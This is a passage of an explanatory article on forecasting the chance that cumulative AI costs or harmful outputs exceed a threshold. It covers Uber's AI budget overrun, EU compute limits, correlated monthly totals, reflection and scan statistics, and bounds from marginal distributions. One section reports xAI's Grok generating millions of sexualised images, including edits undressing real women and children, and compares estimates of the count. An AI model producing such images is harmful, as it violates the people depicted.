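# Estimating the probability that cumulative AI resource use or harmful outputs exceed a threshold

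## How AI costs and harms add up to a threshold

Some quantities in AI matter mainly as totals, such as a company's bill for language models or the number of harmful outputs from a chatbot (responses that a stated rule or judge classifies as harmful). A finance director may want to know how likely the bill is to exceed the budget before December, and a safety team may want to know how likely a newly released model is to produce more than a tolerable number of harmful outputs in its first month. Both want the probability that a total exceeds a threshold by a given date. Forecasting each month separately and adding up the results doesn't give that probability, because one month's amount usually helps predict the next.

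### Uber's AI budget for 2026

In 2026, Uber reportedly spent its AI budget for the whole year within a few months. Its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told Laura Bratton of the technology news site The Information, which first reported the story, that "the budget I thought I would need is blown away already". Bratton attributed the overrun to AI coding tools, especially Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes and edits software on an engineer's instructions. Vendors charge for such agents by the token, the unit of text that language models read and write, so the bill rises with use. Uber had deliberately encouraged use, even ranking its software engineers on leaderboards by how much they used the tools (Fortune, 2026).

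So the claim of an overrun comes from a named executive. Read strictly, though, his words could also describe a budget that was certain to be exceeded later in the year, and the claim that Uber had already "maxed out" the full year's money is Bratton's paraphrase. The sources also disagree on the date. Constellation Research's *Uber controls token spend, outlines AI use cases* reports that the budget lasted four months, while Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) reports that it was gone in the first quarter, and calls it the IT budget in one place and the AI budget in another. April, the month usually given for the overrun, is when Neppalli Naga spoke. Neither Axios nor Uber's own account of its AI costs, *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026), gives the size of the budget. Medisetty, an Uber engineer, doesn't mention the overrun.

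Orosz (2026), in *What will the Staff Engineer role look like in 2027 and beyond?*, published figures from Uber's developer-platform staff showing that Claude Code usage among Uber's engineers nearly doubled, from 32% in December to 63% in February. Retellings often say that it jumped from 32% to 84%, but this appears to combine two different measures. The 84% was the share of developers who used agentic coding tools of any kind.

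We can estimate the pace of spending even without knowing the amount. If a twelve-month budget runs out after four months, spending has averaged three times the planned rate; if it runs out after three months, spending has averaged four times that rate. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, found the overrun unsurprising because Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. This is a fair defence of a single-number budget but a weaker one of a probabilistic forecast, which could have given some weight to a doubling of use without predicting that it would happen.

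### Grok's images on X

Harmful outputs can accumulate even faster. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X that posts pictures at users' request. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Users then flooded the account with requests, many of them to undress women and children in real photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times article, compared the nine days from 31 December to 8 January with the nine days before. Grok's output rose from 311,762 images to more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many.

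The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated how many of these images were harmful from a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million that Grok made over eleven days from 29 December. It classified the sample with an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, which Red Hot Cyber reports scored 95% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms. CCDH's results table, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, lists 12,995 sexualised images in the sample. That is 65%, or about 3 million when scaled to all 4.6 million images. Scaling the 101 sampled images of children in the same way gave an estimate of 23,338.

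A new random sample of 20,000 would probably change the larger figure by no more than about 1%. The estimate for children is based on only 101 cases, so a new sample could easily change it by a fifth.

Most of the dispute is over which images belong in the 3 million. CCDH counted photorealistic pictures of people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as people in sexual positions. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH did not consider the prompts, so it counted an edit that undressed a real person the same way as a picture invented from a text description. Belanger (2026), in *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*, warned that the figure may be inflated. Conger and her colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and arrived at a deliberately conservative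 estimate of 41%, or 1.8 million. Their figure is lower partly because they counted only images of women, over nine days instead of eleven. X and xAI did not respond to their requests for comment. Musk had sued CCDH in 2023 over earlier research on X; a court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

Whether the difference between the two estimates matters depends on the limit. Both estimates of how many sexualised images Grok made are above one million, but only one is above 2.5 million.

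A count from a single day is a limited guide to the total over a longer period. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh had found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over 24 hours. Eleven days at that rate would make about 1.8 million, far short of CCDH's total. Oh may have used a narrower definition, and she may have picked a slow day.

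### The terms

An *increment* is the amount added in one period, such as Uber's token spending in March or Grok's sexualised images on 2 January. The *running total* is the sum of all increments so far. If $x_1$ is the increment of the first period, $x_2$ that of the second and so on, the running total after $n$ periods is

$$S_n = x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n$$

The *threshold* is the stated limit for the running total, and the *horizon* is the date by which the crossing must happen to count. For an annual budget, the horizon is 31 December. The *crossing time* is the first moment the running total reaches the threshold. Uber hasn't published its monthly spending, so this example uses invented numbers. The budget is 120 units, planned as 10 a month, and actual spending from January to April is 15, 25, 35 and 45. The running total is 15, 40, 75 and then 120, so the crossing time is the end of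 April, eight months before the horizon.

In the previous December, a forecaster doesn't know these increments and has to describe them with probabilities. The *marginal distribution* is the probability distribution of one period's increment taken alone, such as the chances that March's increment is under 20 units, between 20 and 30, or higher. Even when the work is predictable, the increment is uncertain because the same task can use quite different numbers of tokens from one run to the next. The *joint distribution* covers all periods together, including how their increments depend on one another, so it also gives the chance that March and April are both expensive. A *path* is one possible sequence of increments from now to the horizon. The four invented months above are the start of one path, and a year in which spending stays at 10 units a month is another.

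*Serial dependence* means that one period's increment helps predict another's. At Uber it probably worked in two directions. An engineer who starts using a coding agent in January is likely still to be using it in March, so one high month makes the next more likely. But the overrun also led Uber to limit employees to 1,500 dollars a month for each agentic coding tool, as a spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg in a report that Willison quoted, and to send smaller tasks to cheaper models. Medisetty found that weekly requests to agents grew 9.4 times between February and August, while total spending had been roughly stable since April. A forecast that extended the winter's growth in spending through the summer would have been far too high.

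A *shared cause* is a condition that shifts many increments or outputs at once. In Medisetty's breakdown of the Uber bill, for example, total spend is the product of the number of users, sessions per user, turns per session, requests per turn, tokens per request, and the price of a token. If nothing else changes, a 20% rise in the token price makes every later monthly bill 20% higher.

With Grok, the shared cause was either Musk's post or the image-editing feature that X had launched two days earlier. They came too close together to tell which one raised the number of images posted on each of the following days. At the pace of the nine days before Musk's post, Grok would have taken 29 days to post a million images of any kind. At the average pace of the next nine days, it took about two days. The restrictions X imposed from 8 January were a shared cause in the opposite direction. *AI-generated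 Image Abuse* (2026), by the European research group AI Forensics, reports that about half of the images it sampled between 25 December and 1 January showed people in minimal attire. By 13 and 14 January, the share was below 10%.

### Spread and correlation in a pair of months

Suppose a small firm's AI bill is equally likely to be $10,000 or $20,000 in January, and the same is true in February. The average for each month is $15,000, and the actual bill is always $5,000 above or below it. The *variance* is the average of the squared distances from the average. Measured in thousands of dollars, every distance is 5, so the variance is 25. The *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance, here 5. It is easier to interpret than the variance because it is in thousands of dollars, and it gives the typical distance between the bill and its average.

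*Correlation* measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, whether two amounts tend to be high together and low together. Let the chances for the two months be these:

| | February: 10,000 | February: 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **January: 10,000** | 40% | 10% |
| **January: 20,000** | 10% | 40% |

The four cells are a joint distribution. Adding along a row or down a column gives the marginal distributions, which are 50% for each amount in each month. To find the correlation, we multiply January's distance from its average by February's. When the months match, the product is 25, since both distances are 5 or both are −5. When they differ, it is −25. The months match 80% of the time, so the average product is 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 25 = 15. Dividing this by the product of the two standard deviations, 5 × 5 = 25, gives a correlation of 0.6. The correlation would be 1 if the months always matched and 0 if they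 were independent, with 25% in each cell.

### Why the average total is not enough

The chance of exceeding a threshold depends on how much of the probability distribution of the year's total lies at or beyond it, so the average total is not enough to determine it. Take a budget of 110 units. If the year's total is equally likely to fall anywhere between 95 and 105, the average is 100 and there is no chance of an overrun. If the total will be either 80 or 120 with equal chances, the average is again 100, but the chance of an overrun is 50%. The average can even be above the budget while an overrun remains unlikely. If there is a 90% chance of a total of 90 and a 10% chance of 300, the average is 111, but the chance of an overrun is only 10%. Dependence between the months also matters because it can widen or narrow the spread of the total.

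### The steps of the estimate

1. State the event: which spending or which outputs count, between which dates, against what limit. Uber's "AI budget" and its "IT budget" would be two different events.
2. Forecast the increment in each period as a marginal distribution, with a range of amounts and their chances.
3. Measure how the periods depend on one another, from past increments where enough exist and from known shared causes where they don't.
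4. Choose a model of that dependence, which turns the separate forecasts into a joint distribution.
5. Simulate a large number of whole paths and count the share in which the running total reaches the threshold by the horizon.
6. Where crossings are so rare that ordinary simulation produces hardly any, use a method built for rare events.
7. Check the forecasts against what happened, update the estimate as new increments come in, and report it together with its assumptions.

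## Stating exactly what counts as crossing the threshold

"Will our chatbot produce too many harmful outputs this spring?" has no probability until someone decides which records would make the answer yes. A usable version is a sentence that two people with the same records would have to judge the same way afterwards:

> Between 1 March and 31 May, the chatbot gives users at least 1,000 responses marked harmful in the company's moderation log as of 14 June.

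The unit is a response, so a conversation with five harmful responses adds five to the running total. The count comes from the log. Naming one source matters even if it is imperfect, because careful counts can differ as widely as the two estimates of Grok's sexualised images did. The count runs from 1 March to the horizon, 31 May, and "at least" means that exactly 1,000 is enough. Reading the log two weeks after the horizon leaves time for late reports from users.

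The choice of unit can also affect whether AI use crosses the threshold. When the token price falls, a company can use more tokens under a cap set in dollars but not under one set in tokens.

### The EU's threshold on training computation

The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold for the cumulative computation used to train a general-purpose model, which is one that can do a wide range of tasks. This computation is measured in floating point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Under paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 51*, in the version consolidated on 27 July 2026, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" when the total is "greater than" $10^{25}$. Such capabilities put the model in a class "with systemic risk", which carries extra obligations.

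Under a strict reading of "greater than", a total of exactly $10^{25}$ operations does not cross the threshold. A training run that uses $2 \times 10^{23}$ operations a day reaches $10^{25}$ at the end of day 50 and exceeds it only on day 51. In practice no total will equal the threshold exactly, so the probability of exceeding it is the same as the probability of reaching it. For small counts, the two probabilities can differ a lot.

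The paragraph doesn't fully define the event, so a forecaster has to supply the missing parts. It gives no time horizon, since the law applies whenever a model passes the limit, and it leaves open whether a failed first attempt at training counts. The limit may also change, because Article 51 lets the Commission amend it as technology develops. "More than $10^{25}$ operations by the end of 2027" is therefore a different event from "more than the legal limit in force at the end of 2027".

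Crossing the limit is also different from ending up in the systemic-risk class. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission's guidelines allow a provider to contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities don't present a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that stayed below the limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planned model has a 60% chance of exceeding $10^{25}$ operations, and that its chance of ending up in the class is 90% if it does and 5% if it doesn't. Its overall chance of ending up in the class is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 56%, whereas a forecast of computation alone gives only the 60% chance of exceeding the limit.

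### Totals that can only grow

The running total of computation used in a training run never falls, and neither do the totals of tokens used and harmful responses given. To determine whether such a total has crossed a threshold by a given time, we therefore only need to check whether it exceeds the threshold at that time.

Write $b$ for the threshold and $\tau$ for the crossing time, the first period $n$ in which $S_n \ge b$. If the running total never reaches $b$, we set $\tau = \infty$. Sande (2024), in *Ergodic Estimation and Model Assessment for Dynamic Exceedance Times*, uses the same convention for the time until a series such as wind speed exceeds a level. The claim is that, for a horizon $T$,

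$$\tau \le T \quad \text{exactly when} \quad S_T \ge b$$

To prove it, suppose first that the crossing happens by $T$. At the crossing time the running total is at least $b$. No later increment is negative, so the total is still at least $b$ at $T$. Now suppose instead that the total at $T$ is at least $b$. Then it reached $b$ at $T$ or earlier, so the crossing time is no later than $T$. The two statements describe the same event and have the same probability:

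$$P(\tau \le T) = P(S_T \ge b)$$

The proof doesn't assume that the increments are independent. Dependence affects the crossing probability only through the distribution of $S_T$. Engineers use the same identity for wear in machines. For a device that fails when its irreversible wear reaches a critical level, *Passage times of perturbed subordinators with application to reliability* (Paroissin and Rabehasaina, 2012) equates the chance of surviving past time $t$ with the chance that the wear at $t$ is still below that level.

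The identity also gives the whole distribution of the crossing time. The chance of crossing in a particular month is the chance that the total has reached the threshold by the end of that month, minus the same chance for the month before. With invented figures for an annual budget:

| End of month | Total has reached the budget | Crossing happens in that month |
|---|---|---|
| September | 5% | 5% (or earlier) |
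| October | 15% | 10% |
| November | 35% | 20% |
| December | 60% | 25% |

The remaining 40% is the chance of no crossing during the year. This is a reason to report the probability of crossing by a date rather than an average crossing time. If there is any chance of never crossing, the average is infinite, and averaging only the paths that cross leaves out the 40% that stay within budget.

A refund can make crossing the threshold during the year different from being over it at the end. If a vendor credits back part of a November bill, spending may pass the budget in November and be under it again on 31 December. A forecaster can avoid this problem by counting gross charges, which never fall. If the net amount matters, the forecaster has to treat the total as a balance that can fall as well as rise.

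### Balances that can fall

Suppose a team has 100 units of prepaid credit with a model vendor. It uses 60 in the first week and 40 in the second, and the service stops. In the third week it adds 80 and uses 30, leaving 50. Someone who looks only at the final balance would conclude that the credit never ran out.

To put this in the same form as before, let $Y_t$ be the credit used minus the credit added since the start. In the example it is 60, then 100, then 50, and the threshold $b$ is the opening credit of 100. The crossing shows up in the highest value so far, $M_T$, which can't fall even when $Y_t$ does. *On competing risk and degradation processes* relies on this property of the running maximum: it never decreases, and it reaches a threshold at the same moment as the process itself. So the identity holds again with the maximum in place of the total:

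$$P(\tau \le T) = P(M_T \ge b)$$

The definition of the event has to specify whether a temporary crossing counts. Paroissin and Rabehasaina discuss a proposal by Barker and Newby to date a device's failure from the *last* time it passes the critical level, because a device that drops back below the level has recovered. For prepaid credit, the first crossing is usually the one that matters, since users lose the service at that point.

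The distribution of a maximum is harder to find than that of a final value, but in one idealised case a short argument gives it. Suppose a path starts from 0 and takes four steps, each up 1 or down 1 with equal chance, and the threshold is 1. Of the 16 equally likely paths, five end above 1 (four at 2 and one at 4), and ten reach 1 at some point (the eight that start with a step up, and the two that start down, up, up). So the chance of ever reaching the threshold is exactly twice the chance of ending above it.

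After a path first reaches 1, every continuation is as likely as its mirror image, which swaps the ups and downs. No path can end exactly at 1 after an even number of steps, so half of the paths that reach 1 end above it and half end below. Every path that ends above 1 must have passed through it, so doubling the number that end above 1 gives the number that ever reached it.

The same argument works for driftless Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose changes over separate stretches of time are independent and normally distributed (the bell curve) with an average of zero. The result is the *reflection principle*:

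$$P(M_T \ge b) = 2\,P(Y_T > b)$$

If the daily change has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the change over $T$ days has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{T}$. With $\sigma = 10$ and $T = 100$, this is 100. A threshold of 100 is then one standard deviation above the average, so under a normal distribution the chance of ending above it is 15.9%. The chance of reaching it at any point during the 100 days is 31.7%.

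This assumes that a person or software watches the balance continuously. If the event depends on a daily or weekly report, the balance can pass the threshold and come back between reports without anyone noticing. The same problem arises with barrier options, financial contracts whose payoff depends on whether a price reaches a set level, because for many of them the price is checked only at fixed times. *A Continuity Correction for Discrete Barrier Options* (Broadie, Glasserman and Kou, 1997) gives a simple and accurate adjustment. When a check first detects a crossing, the balance is usually somewhat past the threshold. For checks $\delta$ days apart, this overshoot averages about $0.5826\,\sigma\sqrt{\delta}$, so we can add this amount to the threshold and use the continuous formula.

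With checks every four days, the overshoot is 0.5826 × 10 × 2 = 11.65. The adjusted threshold is 111.65, or 1.1165 standard deviations, and doubling the normal probability gives about 26%. The other rows follow in the same way:

| When the balance is checked | Chance that a check finds the threshold reached |
|---|---|
| Only on day 100 | 15.9% |
| Every four days | about 26% |
| Every day | about 29% |
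| Continuously | 31.7% |

A simulation has the opposite problem, since it computes the path only at separate moments, although the event may depend on the path at every moment. Almost Sure's *Discrete Barrier Approximations* (2023) lowers the threshold by the same amount to compensate. Without this adjustment, the error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of checks, so halving the error takes four times as many checks. With the adjustment, the error shrank in proportion to the number of checks in a test where about half the paths reached the threshold.

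Almost Sure also gives the chance that a path touched the threshold between two checks that both found it below:

$$p = \exp\left(-\frac{2\,(b - y_1)(b - y_2)}{\sigma^2\,\delta}\right)$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the values at the two checks. If both values are 90 and the checks are four days apart, then $p = e^{-200/400} = e^{-0.5}$, or about 61%. Two consecutive checks that find credit remaining can therefore be weak evidence that it never ran out between them.

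Real prepaid balances don't behave much like driftless Brownian motion. Top-ups arrive in large jumps, and use tends to have a trend, which breaks the symmetry. If $Y_t$ rises so steadily that it is certain to end above $b$, doubling the probability that it ends there gives 200%. There are exact formulas for constant drift, but they don't hold when the drift or the volatility changes over time. The doubling rule is still useful for checking simulation code, which should reproduce it when the trend and the top-ups are switched off.

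### Limits on any rolling window

Some limits apply to every period of a given length, such as "fewer than 10 serious incidents in any 28 days". The count can fall as old incidents drop out of the 28-day window, so whether the threshold was crossed depends on the highest count in any window.

Suppose incidents are independent and occur at a constant rate, with 4 expected per 28 days. The number in one fixed window then follows the *Poisson distribution*, in which the chance of exactly $j$ incidents is $e^{-4}4^j/j!$. Adding the chances for 0 to 9 and subtracting from 1 gives a 0.8% chance of at least 10. (Equality matters here: the chance of *more than* 10 is only 0.3%.)

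There are 13 separate 28-day windows in 364 days. The chance that at least one of them has 10 or more incidents is $1 - (1 - 0.00813)^{13}$, or 10.1%. But this calculation misses clusters that span two windows. If five incidents happen in the last week of one window and five in the first week of the next, each window contains only five of them, although all ten happened within two weeks.

If the window can start at any moment, the chance rises to about a third. Statisticians call the largest count in any such window the *scan statistic*. Terranova, in *Peak finding through Scan Statistics*, gives two approximations for it, one by Alm and one by Naus. Alm's is short enough to work out by hand. Let $\mu$ be the expected number per window, $k$ the limit, and $L$ the length of the whole period in windows. Then

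$$P \approx 1 - F(k-1)\,\exp\left(-\frac{k-\mu}{k}\,\mu\,(L-1)\,p(k-1)\right)$$

where $p(k-1)$ is the Poisson chance of exactly $k-1$ incidents in one window and $F(k-1)$ is the chance of at most $k-1$. With $\mu = 4$, $k = 10$ and $L = 13$, these are 1.323% and 99.19%. The exponent is −0.6 × 48 × 0.01323 = −0.381, and the result is 32%. Naus's longer formula gives 34%. It is probably the better figure, since Alm's is meant for periods much longer than the window, and Terranova found that Naus's agreed with simulations even when few events were expected.

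Treating the overlapping windows as independent would be a serious mistake, because windows that start a day apart share 27 of their 28 days and so nearly always have similar counts. The period contains 337 windows of 28 whole days, and applying the calculation for separate windows to all of them would wrongly give 94%.

The definition of a crossing should also specify how far the window moves at each step, such as a day or a minute. *Corrected Discrete Approximations for the Conditional and Unconditional Distributions of the Continuous Scan Statistic* (Yao, Miao and Lin, 2016) studies an approximation that divides time into short cells, each with at most one event. The error is roughly proportional to the length of a cell.

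The window has to be fixed before anyone looks at the data. The chance of finding 10 incidents in some 28-day stretch of the year is about 34%, but a safety team that notices such a stretch afterward may wrongly quote 0.8%, which is the chance for a single window chosen in advance. These figures assume independent incidents. A shared cause, such as a faulty model update, would make clusters more likely.

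### Events and people affected

A count of harmful events doesn't give the number of people affected, because the same person may be affected more than once. For instance, we can't use the count of Grok's images to work out how many people they showed.

Suppose a service has a fixed group of 100,000 users and 0.1% of them, 100 people, are affected each week. If the same 100 people are affected every week, the share affected over 52 weeks is 0.1%. If no one is affected twice, the share is 52 × 0.1% = 5.2%. The share must be between 0.1% and 5.2%, because the number of people affected over the year can't be smaller than the count for a single week or larger than the sum of the weekly counts.

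Where the answer falls within the range depends on who recurs:

- If every user has the same independent 0.1% chance each week, the share affected at least once is $1 - 0.999^{52}$, or 5.1%.
- If all the risk falls on 1% of users, each with a 10% chance every week, the share is $0.01 \times (1 - 0.9^{52})$, or about 1.0%.

If 100 people are affected each week, the running total of distinct people reaches a threshold of 1,000 in week 10 when nobody is affected twice, but stays at 100 when the same people are affected every week. The weekly figures are identical in both cases, so a forecaster needs records that link events to users, such as pseudonymous account numbers.

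The number of distinct people affected can only grow, so the identity for growing totals applies to it. Each period adds only the people affected for the first time, and that number usually falls as more of those at risk have already been counted. A straight-line projection from the first few weeks would then predict the crossing too early.

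## Why separate forecasts for each period do not determine the total

Two companies can have identical forecasts for each month of the year and very different chances of exceeding the same annual budget. Puccetti and Wang (2015), in *Extremal Dependence Concepts*, note that a set of marginal distributions typically fits infinitely many joint distributions. Each of these can give the total a different distribution.

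Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models* that leading pre-trained forecasting models predict many future periods at once but give only a marginal distribution for each. The easiest way to get a total from these forecasts is *marginal-only sampling*, which means drawing each period's increment independently from its marginal distribution and adding the draws. Baron and colleagues show that this produces jagged, unrealistic paths because it leaves out serial dependence.

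### The variance of a total

The small firm from the first section had a bill of $10,000 or $20,000 in both January and February, and the two bills had a correlation of 0.6. In thousands of dollars, the two-month total has a 40% chance of being 20, a 20% chance of being 30 and a 40% chance of being 40. Its average is 30 and its variance is 0.8 × 100 = 80. If the months were independent, the chances would be 25%, 50% and 25%, and the variance would be 50.

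The difference comes from squaring a sum. If January is $a$ away from its average and February is $b$ away, the total is $a + b$ away, and

$$(a+b)^2 = a^2 + b^2 + 2ab$$

The squares $a^2$ and $b^2$ average 25 each. The product $ab$ averages 15, as we found when calculating the correlation, so the variance is 25 + 25 + 2 × 15 = 80.

With $n$ months, the square of the sum contains one square for each month and twice the product for each pair of months. Suppose every month has the same variance $\sigma^2$, and the correlation between two months depends only on how far apart they are. The correlation between increments $k$ periods apart is the *autocorrelation* at lag $k$, written $\rho_k$. The product for such a pair averages $\rho_k\sigma^2$, and there are $n-k$ such pairs. (A year has 11 pairs of neighbouring months, 10 pairs two months apart, and so on down to January and December.) Adding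 everything up gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(S_n) = n\sigma^2 + 2\sigma^2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}(n-k)\rho_k = n\sigma^2\left[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\rho_k\right]$$

If the months are independent, the bracketed factor is 1 and the standard deviation of the total is $\sqrt{n}\,\sigma$. If they are perfectly correlated, the factor is $n$ and the standard deviation is $n\sigma$, which over twelve months is about three and a half times as large.

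The correlations in this formula are between the months' deviations from their own forecast averages. A planned rise in spending from 80 in January to 120 in December doesn't count as dependence, since the monthly averages already include it.

### An annual budget of 1,400

Suppose a firm forecasts its AI spending for each month as a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, in thousands of dollars. The expected annual total is 1,200, and the annual budget is 1,400. For now, assume that the months are jointly normal, which makes the total normal too.

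If the months are independent, the variance of the total is 12 × 900 = 10,800 and its standard deviation is 103.9. The budget is 200 above the average, or 1.92 standard deviations, so the chance of reaching it is 2.7%.

Now suppose the autocorrelation is 0.8 to the power of the lag, so that neighbouring months have a correlation of 0.8, months two apart have 0.64, and January and December have 0.09. Baron and colleagues use the same pattern, with a different base for each series. The sum in the formula is 2.448, so the term in brackets is 1 + 2 × 2.448 = 5.896. The variance is 10,800 × 5.896, about 63,700, and the standard deviation is 252. The budget is now 0.79 standard deviations above the average, and the chance of reaching it is 21.4%.

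The table gives the results for other strengths of dependence, always with the same monthly forecasts. The last column is for a lower threshold of 1,100.

| Correlation of neighbouring months | Standard deviation of the total | Chance of reaching 1,400 | Chance of reaching 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 104 | 2.7% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 114 | 4.0% | 81% |
| 0.3 | 138 | 7.3% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 170 | 11.9% | 72% |
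| 0.8 | 252 | 21.4% | 65% |
| 1 (perfect correlation) | 360 | 28.9% | 61% |

A forecaster who gets every monthly distribution right but samples the months independently would report a 1 in 37 chance of an overrun when the true chance could be more than 1 in 5. A correlation of 0.1 is too weak to detect reliably in a year or two of monthly data, but even that raises the chance of an overrun by almost half.

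Even if spending doesn't carry over from month to month, the months can be dependent because the forecaster is unsure of the general level. Suppose that monthly spending varies independently around the true level with a standard deviation of 22.4, and that the forecaster's uncertainty about the level has a standard deviation of 20. Each month's variance is then 22.4² + 20², or about 900, as before. An error in the level affects all twelve months, so it adds (12 × 20)² = 57,600 to the variance of the total, while the independent variation adds only 12 × 500 = 6,000. The standard deviation of the total is again 252, and the chance of an overrun is again 21.4%. For a new product with little spending history, uncertainty about the level may be the main source of dependence.

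### When dependence makes a crossing less likely

Positive dependence lowers the chance in the last column of the table because it spreads the total out in both directions, putting more probability above 1,400 but also more below 1,100. The chance of exceeding the average, 1,200, is 50% in every row. The wider spread doesn't require a normal distribution. *Dependence Control at Large* (Sun, 2018), a paper on wireless channels, gives the general result that, with the marginal distributions fixed, stronger positive dependence makes sums more variable without changing their average.

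A threshold below the expected total can matter. Suppose the firm has promised a vendor to spend at least 1,100 in exchange for a discount. The chance of falling short is 17% if the months are independent and 35% if they have a correlation of 0.8.

The reversal is stronger for the chance of at least one event. Suppose a deployed model has a 2% chance each month of causing a serious incident. If the months are independent, the chance of at least one month with an incident in a year is $1 - 0.98^{12}$, or 21.5%. If incidents happen in every month or in none, perhaps because the model either has a certain flaw or doesn't, the chance is only 2%. The expected number of months with an incident is 0.24 in both cases.

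| Months with an incident | Independent | All or none |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 21.5% | 2% |
| At least 2 | 2.3% | 2% |
| At least 3 | 0.15% | 2% |

Here the threshold of one is well above the average of 0.24, and dependence still lowers the chance of reaching it. The effect of dependence therefore changes direction at the average for symmetric distributions such as the normal, but at a different point for skewed totals. *Risk Aggregation*, by Embrechts and Puccetti, compares three identical skewed losses, each with an average of 3, when they are independent and when they rise and fall together. The chance of exceeding a given total is higher under independence up to a point slightly above the average total of 9, and lower beyond it. The total with a 1% chance of being exceeded is 17.4 under independence and 25.2 when the losses move together.

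### Normal months with a total that isn't normal

The budget calculation assumed that the months were *jointly* normal, which is a stronger condition than each month being normal. Without joint normality, even the monthly forecasts and all the correlations between months don't determine the probability that the total exceeds the budget.

Suppose the firm is equally likely to have a busy year or a quiet year, depending on whether its engineers adopt a new coding agent. In a busy year, each month's spending comes from the top half of its distribution, and in a quiet year from the bottom half. Given the type of year, the months are independent. Each month on its own still has the same normal distribution, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 30.

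The top half of that distribution averages 123.9, so a busy year averages 1,487, with a standard deviation of 63, and exceeds 1,400 about 93% of the time. A quiet year averages 913 and almost never exceeds 1,400. The overall chance of an overrun is therefore about 46%, far more than the 28.9% under perfect correlation.

The correlation between any two months in this example is only 0.64. With that correlation, the variance formula correctly gives a standard deviation of 294 for the total. But treating the total as normally distributed would give a 25% chance of an overrun, when the true chance is 46%. The error arises because the total's distribution has two peaks, near 913 and 1,487, and the budget is just below the upper one.

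### What the marginal distributions alone can establish

Even if the forecaster knows nothing about how the amounts in different periods depend on each other, the marginal distributions still limit the probability that the total exceeds the threshold. In a simple example, two amounts are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 (a *uniform* distribution), and the threshold for their sum is 1.5.

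- If the amounts are independent, every point in a square with sides of 1 is equally likely. The points whose coordinates add up to at least 1.5 form a right triangle in one corner with two sides of 0.5. Its area is 0.125, so the chance is 12.5%.
- If the amounts are always equal, both must be at least 0.75, which has a chance of 25%.
- If the second amount is always 1 minus the first, the sum is always 1 and the chance is 0%.
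- Suppose the second amount equals the first when the first is below 0.5, and is 1.5 minus the first otherwise. The second amount is still uniform, because the rule only reverses the order of the values in the upper half. The sum is exactly 1.5 whenever the first amount is at least 0.5, so the chance is 50%.

However the two amounts are related, the probability that their sum reaches 1.5 is at most 50%. Neither amount can exceed 1, so the sum can reach 1.5 only if the first amount is at least 0.5, which happens half the time.

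For any two amounts $X$ and $Y$ and a threshold $s$, we can find such limits by splitting the threshold into two parts, $x + y = s$. If $X$ is below $x$ and $Y$ is below $y$, the sum is below $s$. To reach $s$, at least one of the amounts must therefore reach its own part, which gives the upper limit below. If both reach their parts, the sum reaches $s$, which gives the lower limit:

$$P(X \ge x) + P(Y \ge y) - 1 \;\le\; P(X+Y \ge s) \;\le\; P(X \ge x) + P(Y \ge y)$$

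This holds for every split, so we can use the one that gives the tightest limit. For the two uniform amounts, splitting 1.5 into 0.75 and 0.75 gives an upper limit of 25% + 25% = 50%. No split gives a lower limit above 0%. An even split also gives the tightest upper limit for two months with the same normal distribution and a threshold above their average total, a case related to the one in *Explicit Bounds for the Distribution Function of the Sum* (2011). That limit is exactly twice the chance under perfect correlation. With our monthly figures and a two-month threshold of 260, the limit is 31.7% and the chance under perfect correlation is 15.9%.

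According to Puccetti and Wang, the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov gave his student G. D. Makarov the problem of finding the best possible limits. Makarov solved it for two amounts in the early 1980s, and Ludger Rüschendorf independently proved the same result. Zhang and Richardson (2024), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, correct several later mistakes, which they attribute partly to papers using different conventions, such as "less than" in one and "at most" in another.

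The distinction between "at least" and "more than" matters little for the uniform amounts. The chance that their sum is *more than* 1.5 can get arbitrarily close to 50% but can't reach it. If it did, both amounts would have to be in their upper halves at the same time. Each would then average 0.75, so their sum would average exactly 1.5 and couldn't always be higher. The distinction matters much more in an example with counts from Zhang and Richardson, where one event has a 50% chance and another 40%. By their bounds, the chance of at least one event can be as high as 90%, but the chance of more than one can't exceed 40%.

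### Limits for the twelve-month budget

For twelve months, splitting the threshold no longer helps. An even split gives each month a part of 116.7, and adding up twelve chances of 28.9% gives an upper limit of 347%. Embrechts and Puccetti (2006), in *Bounds for Functions of Dependent Risks*, proved a better limit for sums of many amounts. For $n$ amounts that can't be negative and have the same continuous distribution, *Risk Aggregation* gives it as

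$$P(S_n \ge s) \;\le\; n \min_{r < s/n} \frac{\int_r^{\,s-(n-1)r} P(X > x)\,dx}{s - nr}$$

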